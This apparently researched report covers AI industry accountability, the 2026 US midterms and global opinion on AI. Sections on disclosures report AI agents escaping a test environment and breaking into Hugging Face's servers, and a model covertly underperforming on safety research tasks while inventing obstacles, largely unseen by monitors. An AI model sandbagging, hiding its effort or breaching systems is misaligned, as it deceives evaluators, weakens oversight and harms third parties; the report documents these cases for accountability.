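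VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but several of its other criticisms are sound. Anthropic said that 94.2% of findings were valid, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. Among the findings that maintainers had also rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In June Epoch AI thought that Mythos's real advantages in finding flaws might be fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. The advantage in judging severity now looks doubtful, unless older models exaggerate even more.

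VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, and it found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of them. It treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the project aimed to find flaws before attackers did, so the low number could equally mean that the project was working.

Anthropic responded by admitting in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it could not keep up, saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". People had checked about 900 findings a month since April. At that pace, the remaining 31,600 would take nearly three years to check, and the total was growing by about 6,000 a month. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

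This saves Anthropic work but leaves some of it to volunteers. According to VulnCheck, Stenberg had ruled on 25 recent reports about curl by November, and 19 described no vulnerability. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic about the criticisms for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* but had no answer by publication.

These counts exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly. Outsiders can't tell whether that part of the project is its biggest success or a disappointment.

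### OpenAI's two revenue figures

In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. Annualised revenue is the sales of a recent period, often a single month, projected over a year. On 8 October the *Financial Times*, citing documents that OpenAI's backers had received, put the figure at close to $50 billion. Technology shares fell that day. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and the data center operator CoreWeave lost 8% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

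*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the $20 billion gap between reported figures to accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts all $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share. Both methods follow US accounting rules. The higher figure restated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

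So both numbers can be right, and nobody has shown that OpenAI lied. But if this explanation is correct, partners were keeping about $20 billion a year of what customers paid for OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would let anyone confirm this.

The lower figure, $50 billion, roughly fits OpenAI's other reported numbers. Wheatley reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had grown by 77% in the third quarter. If it ended the quarter at $50 billion, it started at about $28 billion, and steady growth between the two would have brought in just under $10 billion over the three months. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion. All these numbers come from OpenAI or from people who have seen its figures, so the match shows only that its account is consistent.

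OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below what the company had expected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" but declined to say how it calculates the figure. Landymore writes that the company adds subscription income to a forecast of how much customers will use its products (*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). If so, investors have been judging OpenAI partly by its own forecasts.

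A stock market listing would settle much of this, because OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* notes that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June, then postponed it. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Anthropic listed in November, so investors will soon be able to compare its earlier claims with its accounts.

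### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has told the public that outsiders can examine its safety work. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

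News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), on 8 October the three published an open letter denying wrongdoing, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the researchers' side. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive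 details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. An outsider would need to read the policy and the messages, and know whether OpenAI had let other employees share similar material, to decide between the accounts. OpenAI has published none of this. It may have good reason, since the material could be confidential, but it was asking people to trust it on the matter in dispute.

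Whoever is right about the dismissals, they matter for outside checks because evaluators learn a lot from staff who know where to look. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what its staff may tell an evaluator. California's SB 53 protects employees who report concerns about serious dangers to the authorities or their managers, but not those who report them only to a private evaluator like METR.

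Another member of OpenAI's safety team, David Robinson, resigned that month. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Hashim and Irwin, he praised his colleagues but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI labs to run like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one human error could not cause a disaster. Robinson left by choice, so OpenAI's account of the firings doesn't explain his criticism.

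### Proofs that anyone can check

Some of the companies' most surprising claims turned out to be correct. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most famous open problem in their field. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to exaggerate.

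Nobody had to trust Anthropic, because Alpöge published the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second. The people checking it didn't need to read it all. They had to run the checking program, confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, and make sure the proof relied on no extra assumptions. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran his own computer checks and confirmed both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

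OpenAI had a similar success in May, when one of its models disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

Mathematics is unusually easy to check because a proof contains all the evidence needed to verify it. But the Lean file shows only that the theorem is true. People still depend on Alpöge's account of how much of the work Claude did. He described guiding the approach until the model "far outpaced" him near the end.

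### Publishing bad news

Companies have also responded to distrust by disclosing their own failures. Anthropic's September and October reports on its models' unintended actions are the fullest examples. Such admissions are usually more believable than boasts, because a company has little reason to invent bad news. But they can still serve the company's interests, since admitting that a model broke into a real business also shows customers how capable the model is.

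OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November, is harder to read as advertising. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16% in the capability tasks, and its output did not mention that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

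OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and said that for some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly. The company did not find the exact cause. Its own monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and outsiders could not easily have discovered any of this.

A month earlier, Sam Altman had acknowledged in an interview with Politico that OpenAI had not made public a number of incidents in which its models had got out of control. He called for a new system of liability for companies whose models carry out hacking attacks by themselves. He also gave critics another statement to quote when he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

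His admission means that published incidents can't be used to measure how often models misbehave. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because the company that reports the most incidents may be the most honest one.

There is more evidence that disclosure gives critics material than that it wins over the public. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, a problem that became widely known when OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. VulnCheck based its criticism of Project Glasswing on Anthropic's own ledger, and Anthropic would have avoided that criticism if it had not published the ledger. But the Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had delayed telling them about the false tip, and faster disclosure would have avoided that complaint.

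Specialists have given the companies some credit. In June VulnCheck called the ledger "a meaningful first step". Fluid Attacks, another security firm, praised Anthropic's dashboard because outsiders can follow a suspected flaw from discovery to repair, and so observe the ability that is claimed for a model. Specialists used the ledger both to criticise Anthropic and to correct that criticism, as Cornelißen did with the 629 fixes.

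Investors did not seem to mind the bad news in Anthropic's report on unintended actions. The company raised $81 billion in its November listing a few weeks later, and in early December its shares were 45% above the offer price. But shareholders mostly care about profits, so this is weak evidence of trust in the company's safety work.

There is hardly any evidence on whether disclosure helps a company's standing with the general public. Pew measured confidence in AI companies in February 2026, before any of these disclosures, and most people already had little or none. To find out, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after they heard about a disclosure, and compare a company that admitted a problem itself with one that a journalist exposed.

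Until then, companies have an incentive to stay silent, because one that voluntarily discloses a problem draws headlines and lawsuits that a rival with the same problem avoids by not reporting it. Requiring every company to disclose would remove that disadvantage. SB 53 requires companies to report serious safety incidents, but to a state office instead of the public, and a false tip like the one in Philadelphia would probably not count as serious.

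### What outsiders still cannot verify

Even a good independent review may depend on the companies for its evidence. Epoch AI took many of the scores in its index from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their own models. Anthropic designed and ran one of the four tests that raised Mythos's score the most. The other three were not Anthropic's, so the conclusion probably holds, but an evaluator with free access to the models could have rerun all the tests.

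Outsiders know even less about models that the companies have not released. The leading labs use stronger models internally than they sell, and outside evaluators get access to those internal models only by invitation. Anthropic also relied on its own reading of its records when it concluded that its models had not tried to hide their break-ins.

A more basic problem is that evaluators judge what a model can do by scoring its results on tasks, which works only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI noticed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance because its staff used the model every day, and it measured the effect by giving the model the same kind of task under two descriptions. An evaluator with a few weeks of access to a model that underperformed on every task would have no such comparison to make and could report that the model was less capable than it was.

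## The November 2026 elections and the next Congress

Outside evaluators can examine a company's most powerful models only if the company invites them. Congress could pass a federal law giving them a right to do so without an invitation, and on 3 November 2026 voters gave Democrats control of Congress. The party won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). By 3 December it had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, its largest majority in more than 30 years (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

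Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa from Republicans, and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). People disagree about whether AI had much to do with these results.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

Three of the best-known winners had campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads saying that one of the world's largest data centers was being built in Wood County because Senator Jon Husted had given $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran "Data Center Darline" ads that portrayed Senator Darline Graham as more interested in promoting Trump's data center than in lowering the cost of living. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers and beat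 Governor Greg Abbott. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) estimates that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers.

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard line on data centers. Republican candidates could see the same polls, and NPR (2026) reported in September that many of them wanted to slow construction, which put them at odds with Trump. He admitted that data centers could "use a little public relations help" but was still urging states to build them.

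Newsweek also scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. This sounds damning, but the article doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters as well. If 70% of all House Republicans were, a random 15 would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight. The count also dates from the morning after the election, and Democrats went on to gain at least 44 seats. (The article's figure for senators, "two of the five", or "60 percent", is a slip. Two of five is 40%.)

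### Prices, the Iran war and corruption

Republicans had many problems besides AI. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a poll of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance, 64% thought the country was on the wrong track and 46% called the economy poor. Pew found in October that the economy was the top issue for voters overall (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The Associated Press story that ABC News carried doesn't mention AI. It attributes the result to anger over high prices and the war with Iran, and to concern about corruption.

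Shakeel Hashim agrees, though he writes about AI policy for the newsletter Transformer and has reason to want AI to be important. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), he writes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, while more than half in the exit polls said data centers were a major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible because NBC had voters choose one issue, while the exit poll let them call any number of issues major.

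Even 3% of voters could have mattered a little. If they would otherwise have split evenly, but data centers led them to vote 80% to 20% for Democrats, that would have added 1.8 points to the Democrats' national lead, which was nine points in the pre-election study. Democrats would have won comfortably without it. But the Democrat in Minnesota's 1st District won by only 317 votes out of more than 325,000, or about 0.1 points, and almost any issue could have decided a race that close.

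CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed one in their community voted Democratic. This is weak evidence because about 53% of all likely voters planned to vote Democratic, so most members of almost any large group probably did. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a new data center nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

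Some evidence suggests that data centers were a poor issue to campaign on. Operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* before the vote that attacks on data centers weren't working well, and Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with little contrast to offer. That could well be true in Texas, where Abbott had halted approvals in August. But Democrats in hard races may be more likely to try a populist message, so their worse results can't show that the ads hurt them.

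The climate advocacy group Climate Power commissioned an exit poll from Hart Research that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In a March poll, voters had been evenly divided over which party would handle AI better. The two polls asked about different things, and Climate Power has a cause to promote, but Democrats probably did gain on the issue. Voters who preferred Democrats on data centers may still have voted for them for other reasons, such as the price of petrol.

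Democrats also deliberately tied data centers to prices and corruption, which makes the issues hard to separate. Brown's ad was about a politician giving public money to billionaires. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption" and used data centers as his example of both, because their builders got tax breaks while voters' electricity bills rose.

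Researchers could still learn more from the votes in Ohio, where 21 local data center measures were on the same ballot as the Senate race. If places with a measure swung to Brown no more than similar places without one, anger about data centers probably stayed local. Surveys that follow the same people over several years could show whether opponents of data centers switched parties in 2026 or had been Democrats all along. For now, the best guess is that data centers added a little to a victory that had other causes, and that they affected what politicians promised much more than who won.

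### What Democrats plan to do

AI policy will have to compete with other issues for the new Congress's time. The Democrats' 100-day agenda begins with votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits. Their planned investigations include one into how Trump and his family have become wealthier since he returned to office. Tom Suozzi, a centrist from New York, wants the House to spend 75% of its time on the cost of living.

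According to a Reuters report described in Wilkins (2026), *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, Democrats are preparing many AI bills anyway. Some would protect households from rising energy prices near data centers. Husted's bill on the subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had failed to pass. Another bill would define which product liability rules apply to AI companies, which could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product. A judge has yet to decide that question in the lawsuits that families have brought against OpenAI in California.

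Investigations are easier than legislation because a committee can subpoena documents without a new law or the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests. Committees could ask for material companies have kept private, such as messages about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, or its records of unpublicized incidents in which models got out of control.

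Limits on building data centers may come mostly from the states. Hinojosa can act on her promise in Texas without waiting for Congress, although James Talarico, the state's senator-elect, has said the federal government should step in. Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the vote that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity, Hashim reports. That growth might be delayed rather than lost, and companies that can't build in Texas may be able to build elsewhere.

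The 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to ban AI companions for minors is an obvious place to start on child safety, because it already has a sponsor in each party. Like all unpassed bills, it will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Rules for frontier models

Members of Congress had proposed several plans for frontier AI before the election, and Hashim and Irwin described most of them in October. The plans differ mainly in what they would do about state laws.

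| Proposal | Main requirements | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, R, and Trahan, D) | Safety and transparency duties for frontier developers | Overrides some of them |
| Reported bill from John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Under negotiation; a Senate draft reported in September, probably the same bill, would let the government block unsafe models | The September draft overrides some of them |
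| Planned bill from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (both D) | A federal agency to set standards, and an emergency switch to shut models down | Both sponsors dislike the FRONTIER Act's preemption |
| Framework from Maria Cantwell (D) | "Constant oversight" by the government and independent experts | Does not discuss preemption |

Nathaniel Moran of Texas and other members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The act may be easier to pass than a full set of rules, because Congress could create that power without affecting state laws. It would also do less, because a shutdown comes after something has gone wrong.

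Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft bill in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. On 1 December Trahan announced that she was strengthening it. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies. Like airlines, developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, which should reveal weaknesses before they cause a disaster. If a developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific changes or pause the model.

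The evaluators may be the most important addition, because a government can't sensibly use a power to pause models if it learns about dangers only from the developer, as it mostly has so far. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to depend on it, or hope to work for it, so the bill would need to protect their independence.

Trahan's pause is weaker than the licence Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for in 2023, because a developer could release a model first and the government would have to find a reason to stop it. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass something closer to a licence in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, who has to find the votes, describes the original bill's requirements as "table stakes", meaning the least that Congress should now accept.

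### Divisions within each party

Democrats disagree most about preemption. Many considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of it, and party leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Democrats also have more state laws to protect now. Trahan notes that Illinois requires yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers, and that California will soon certify the evaluators who work with them. In 2025 preemption would mostly have blocked future state laws, but in 2027 it could override laws already in effect.

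The party is also divided about how far to go. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, want to ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a public jobs programme modelled on the New Deal for people who lose work to AI. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, told Reuters that the party would seek "responsible regulations" while "fostering innovation". Franzen concludes that the winners have no single mandate on AI. Their campaigns support this, because a promise to stop a data center doesn't commit a candidate to a position on testing models.

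In Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, expects trouble because nearly every politician now claims to be against AI. He says progressives, centrists and conservatives will all present very different bills as ways of standing up to big technology companies. It isn't clear whether voters mostly want cheaper electricity or less powerful companies. A bill that makes data centers pay for their own electricity could satisfy voters who want the former without giving anything to those who want the latter.

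Among Republicans, the clearest split is between Trump and members who have to face voters again. Brett Guthrie, who had put the moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 tax bill, partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act in October. Thune, the outgoing majority leader, was negotiating with a Democrat. But many Republicans still want preemption in return for any new rules. After Cantwell published her framework, Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, said there would be no compromise unless she got serious about preemption.

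Newsweek's scorecard gives some idea of where the parties might agree. Their average scores were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide wide disagreement within a party, and politicians may not vote in line with their public statements. Still, the scores suggest that a bill on frontier safety is more likely to attract Republicans than a national moratorium on data centers is, even though data centers got far more attention in the campaign.

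### Sixty votes and a veto

House Democrats can pass a bill even if more than 40 of their own members vote against it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans. That is few compared with the number of Republicans who have criticised AI companies. But those four could demand preemption in return, which might lose as many Democratic votes as it gains Republican ones.

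Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. A bill written only to satisfy supporters of strict regulation would probably not win that many Republican votes. Londoño (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump's veto is a reason for Democrats to settle for light rules that address the main concerns.

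Hashim thinks Trump might sign something stronger, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who told him to side with the industry. This is possible, but Trump has close ties to that industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump in 2025 and dined with him at a fundraiser less than three weeks before the election, according to reports cited by Franzen. In June, Trump signed the order on pre-release review once he thought enough of the industry accepted it. If he behaves the same way in 2027, the companies' opinion of a bill may matter more to him than the election result.

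### The companies after the vote

Investors reacted to the election first. Wilkins reports that worries about new rules set off heavy selling of AI chip stocks and the largest one-day loss in the history of the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies. He doesn't say whether the record was in points or in percent, and the index has risen so far that even a moderate percentage fall can set a record in points. Even so, analysts cited in Revell (2026), *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected spending on AI to remain strong in 2027.

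Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Other companies had already begun to accept some regulation. Hashim expects them to keep doing so, because they don't want to anger the new Congress and have to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029.

The companies' proposals from before the election suggest they will want different bills. Anthropic proposed binding rules in June, so it would find it hard to oppose a bill like Trahan's revision. Meta's preferences are clearest from the accord that executives signed at the White House in September. Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language that became the accord, according to a Semafor report cited by Franzen. The accord relies on company-run safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It creates no regulator but leaves room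 for later legislation. Since March 2025, OpenAI has wanted federal rules in return for relief from state ones. The technology writer Casey Newton expects the industry to push for preemption again, according to a summary of his newsletter Platformer in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the closing weeks of the old Congress to pass their preferred AI bill. Republicans controlled both houses until January, so this was the last chance for supporters of preemption to act with a majority. But Republicans had 53 senators and needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and Democrats had little reason to make a deal in December because they would be in a stronger position in January. The FRONTIER Act, one of the two bills those Democrats had worried about, was still being revised on 1 December.

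### The warning from social media

Newton warns that Congress has failed at something similar before. After the 2016 election, politicians in both parties were furious with social media companies and summoned their executives to hearings, but Congress never passed broad rules for them, only narrow laws such as one in 2018 on online sex trafficking and one in 2025 on intimate images shared without consent. Judges and juries imposed most of the other limits on the companies, but they did so slowly, and New Mexico's award against Meta came ten years after the election.

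Newton thinks Democrats could repeat three mistakes. The first is having no clear goal. Democrats wanted social media companies to remove more false and foreign content, while many Republicans thought they removed too much, so anger in both parties didn't produce a law. People who want "safe" AI also disagree about what that means. The second mistake is having no backup if Trump or a Senate minority blocks their first plan. The third, he worries, is that the opponents of AI companies work separately. The local groups fighting data centers, for example, rarely talk to the parents of children harmed by chatbots or to the super PACs that campaign for AI safety.

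Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told Hendrix that Congress's first interest in regulating AI, after ChatGPT appeared, lasted about six months. He thinks that another opportunity may be opening but that nobody can yet tell where it will lead.

Congress is in some ways better placed to regulate AI than it was to regulate social media in 2016. Several states already have frontier safety laws that it could copy, and at least one leading company has asked for binding rules. Trahan's bill, which had no equivalent in 2016, has a Republican co-author and received months of criticism from outside groups before the new Congress began. But Congress may have less time. Social media changed fairly slowly while Congress argued about it, whereas Newton notes that most AI industry leaders think hugely powerful systems may arrive within two years, the length of the new Congress.

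## The backlash outside the United States

The next Congress will be responding to a backlash that few other countries have seen on the same scale. People elsewhere use the same chatbots as Americans and hear the same executives forecast mass unemployment, so the products and forecasts alone probably do not explain the American backlash.

### Less concern, but little more excitement

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries its usual question about whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, just ahead of Australia, Brazil and Greece. It was 39% in the United Kingdom, 29% in Germany, 28% in Japan, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

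People in the less worried countries were not much more enthusiastic than Americans. Only 10% of Americans were mainly excited, but the median across countries was 16%, and no country reached 30%. In South Korea, 61% were equally concerned and excited. In India, about a quarter of respondents gave no answer, and excluding them raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26%.

Pew interviewed people by phone or face to face in most countries but relied mainly on online panels in the United States and Australia, which ranked first and third. People often give more negative answers when no interviewer is listening, so the American lead may be slightly exaggerated. The lead is probably real, though, because Ipsos, which interviews mostly online, finds a similar pattern. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons were more nervous and less excited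 about AI than people in most other countries (Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*). In Britain 62% were nervous, compared with an average of 50% (Ipsos' *The British reserve*).

Other countries' rankings depend more on the poll. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports an October survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries. Americans rejected the growing use of AI by 49% to 17%, Britons by 46% to 18% and Germans by 42% to 16%. Germans looked fairly relaxed in Pew's survey but almost as hostile as Americans in this one, perhaps because people can be equally excited and concerned about AI and still want less of it.

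Brazilians were nearly as concerned about AI as Americans in Pew's survey, but they embraced it by 35% to 24% in Edelman's. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, whereas Edelman polled online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns, in discussing a different global survey, that online samples in emerging economies tend to include too many young, urban and educated people.

A 15-country poll by the British research firm Public First, which has no connection to the American super PAC network, found that views of AI were most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

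### How far to trust the Chinese figures

Surveys usually rank China among the countries most enthusiastic about AI. The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026) reports that 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans in a KPMG survey said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In Edelman's poll, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

These are online samples, and Chinese respondents may not feel free to criticise something the government has made a national goal. Lawfare describes AI in China as above all a state-led initiative, part of official plans since 2017. Edelman asked people in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI. News coverage may also affect Chinese opinion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, cites a study that found almost no discussion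 of risk in Chinese state-aligned media.

Some of the Chinese enthusiasm for AI may be fear of falling behind. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China’s Last Bus*, argues that the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught Chinese people to treat adapting as the only permissible response to disruption. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, points to the different job prospects of young people in the two countries. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the youth unemployment rate of nearly 17% that Qian cites.

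Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. Even if a third of the Chinese respondents who told KPMG that the benefits outweighed the risks were hiding doubts, 46% would sincerely believe it, well above the American figure. Pew also found little concern in Japan, South Korea and India, which are democracies.

### Trust, jobs and growth

Many commentators attribute American hostility to low trust in government. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%. Greece was not in that survey, but in Pew's, only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, half the share of Americans who trusted theirs. The table adds a broader measure from Edelman (2026), an index of trust in business, government, the media and nonprofits.

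| Country | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 | Trust own government to regulate AI, 2025 | General trust index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 31% | 47 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% | 44 |
| Germany | 29% | 49% | 44 |
| Japan | 28% | 32% | 38 |
| India | 19% | 65% | 74 |
| South Korea | 16% | 46% | 46 |

Japanese people trust their government on AI about as little as Americans do and trust institutions in general even less, yet far fewer of them are mainly concerned about AI. Across the 21 countries in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys, the correlation between concern and trust in government on AI is about −0.2, so differences in trust account for only about 5% of the differences in concern.

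Expectations about jobs match the pattern better. In another survey that Stanford HAI cites, about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. More than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India expected the opposite, and in Pew's survey, concern in each of those five countries was at most a point above the median. People have less reason to fear automation if they expect their economy to grow or live in a country short of workers, such as Japan. But expecting job losses is part of being worried about AI, so the two surveys may partly measure the same opinion.

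Pessimism about jobs is also common abroad, according to a newer Pew survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). But young Americans seem unusually distrustful of AI. Edelman found that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted it, compared with 53% of young Germans and 59% of young Britons.

People's general view of science may matter more than any of this. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. The finding is a little circular, since AI is a technology, and it doesn't explain why some countries are more optimistic about science than others.

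These surveys also weaken Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that gloomy talk from AI developers turned people against AI. People in English-speaking countries hear that talk most directly and are among the most worried, but so are people in Italy, Brazil and Greece.

### Britain's fight over copyright

Britain is probably the best comparison for the United States because attitudes to AI are similar there. In a nine-country survey by the pollster Mandate, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, against 35% in continental Europe, according to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*. But Britain's biggest political fight with AI companies was about copyright.

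In December 2024 the British government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. OpenAI and Google wanted a broader exception. Musicians, writers and newspapers soon dominated the debate. More than 1,000 musicians released a near-silent album in protest, and Elton John and Paul McCartney spoke out against the plan. In the House of Lords, the film-maker Beeban Kidron repeatedly won votes for an amendment to a data bill that would have made companies disclose what they had trained on. The government used its majority in the Commons to remove the amendment each time, and the bill passed without it in June 2025.

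The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI drew about 11,500 responses. Only 3% supported the government's preferred option, while 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence to use copyrighted work in every case. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures reflect how well artists had organised rather than what the public thought. By March 2026 ministers no longer had a preferred option.

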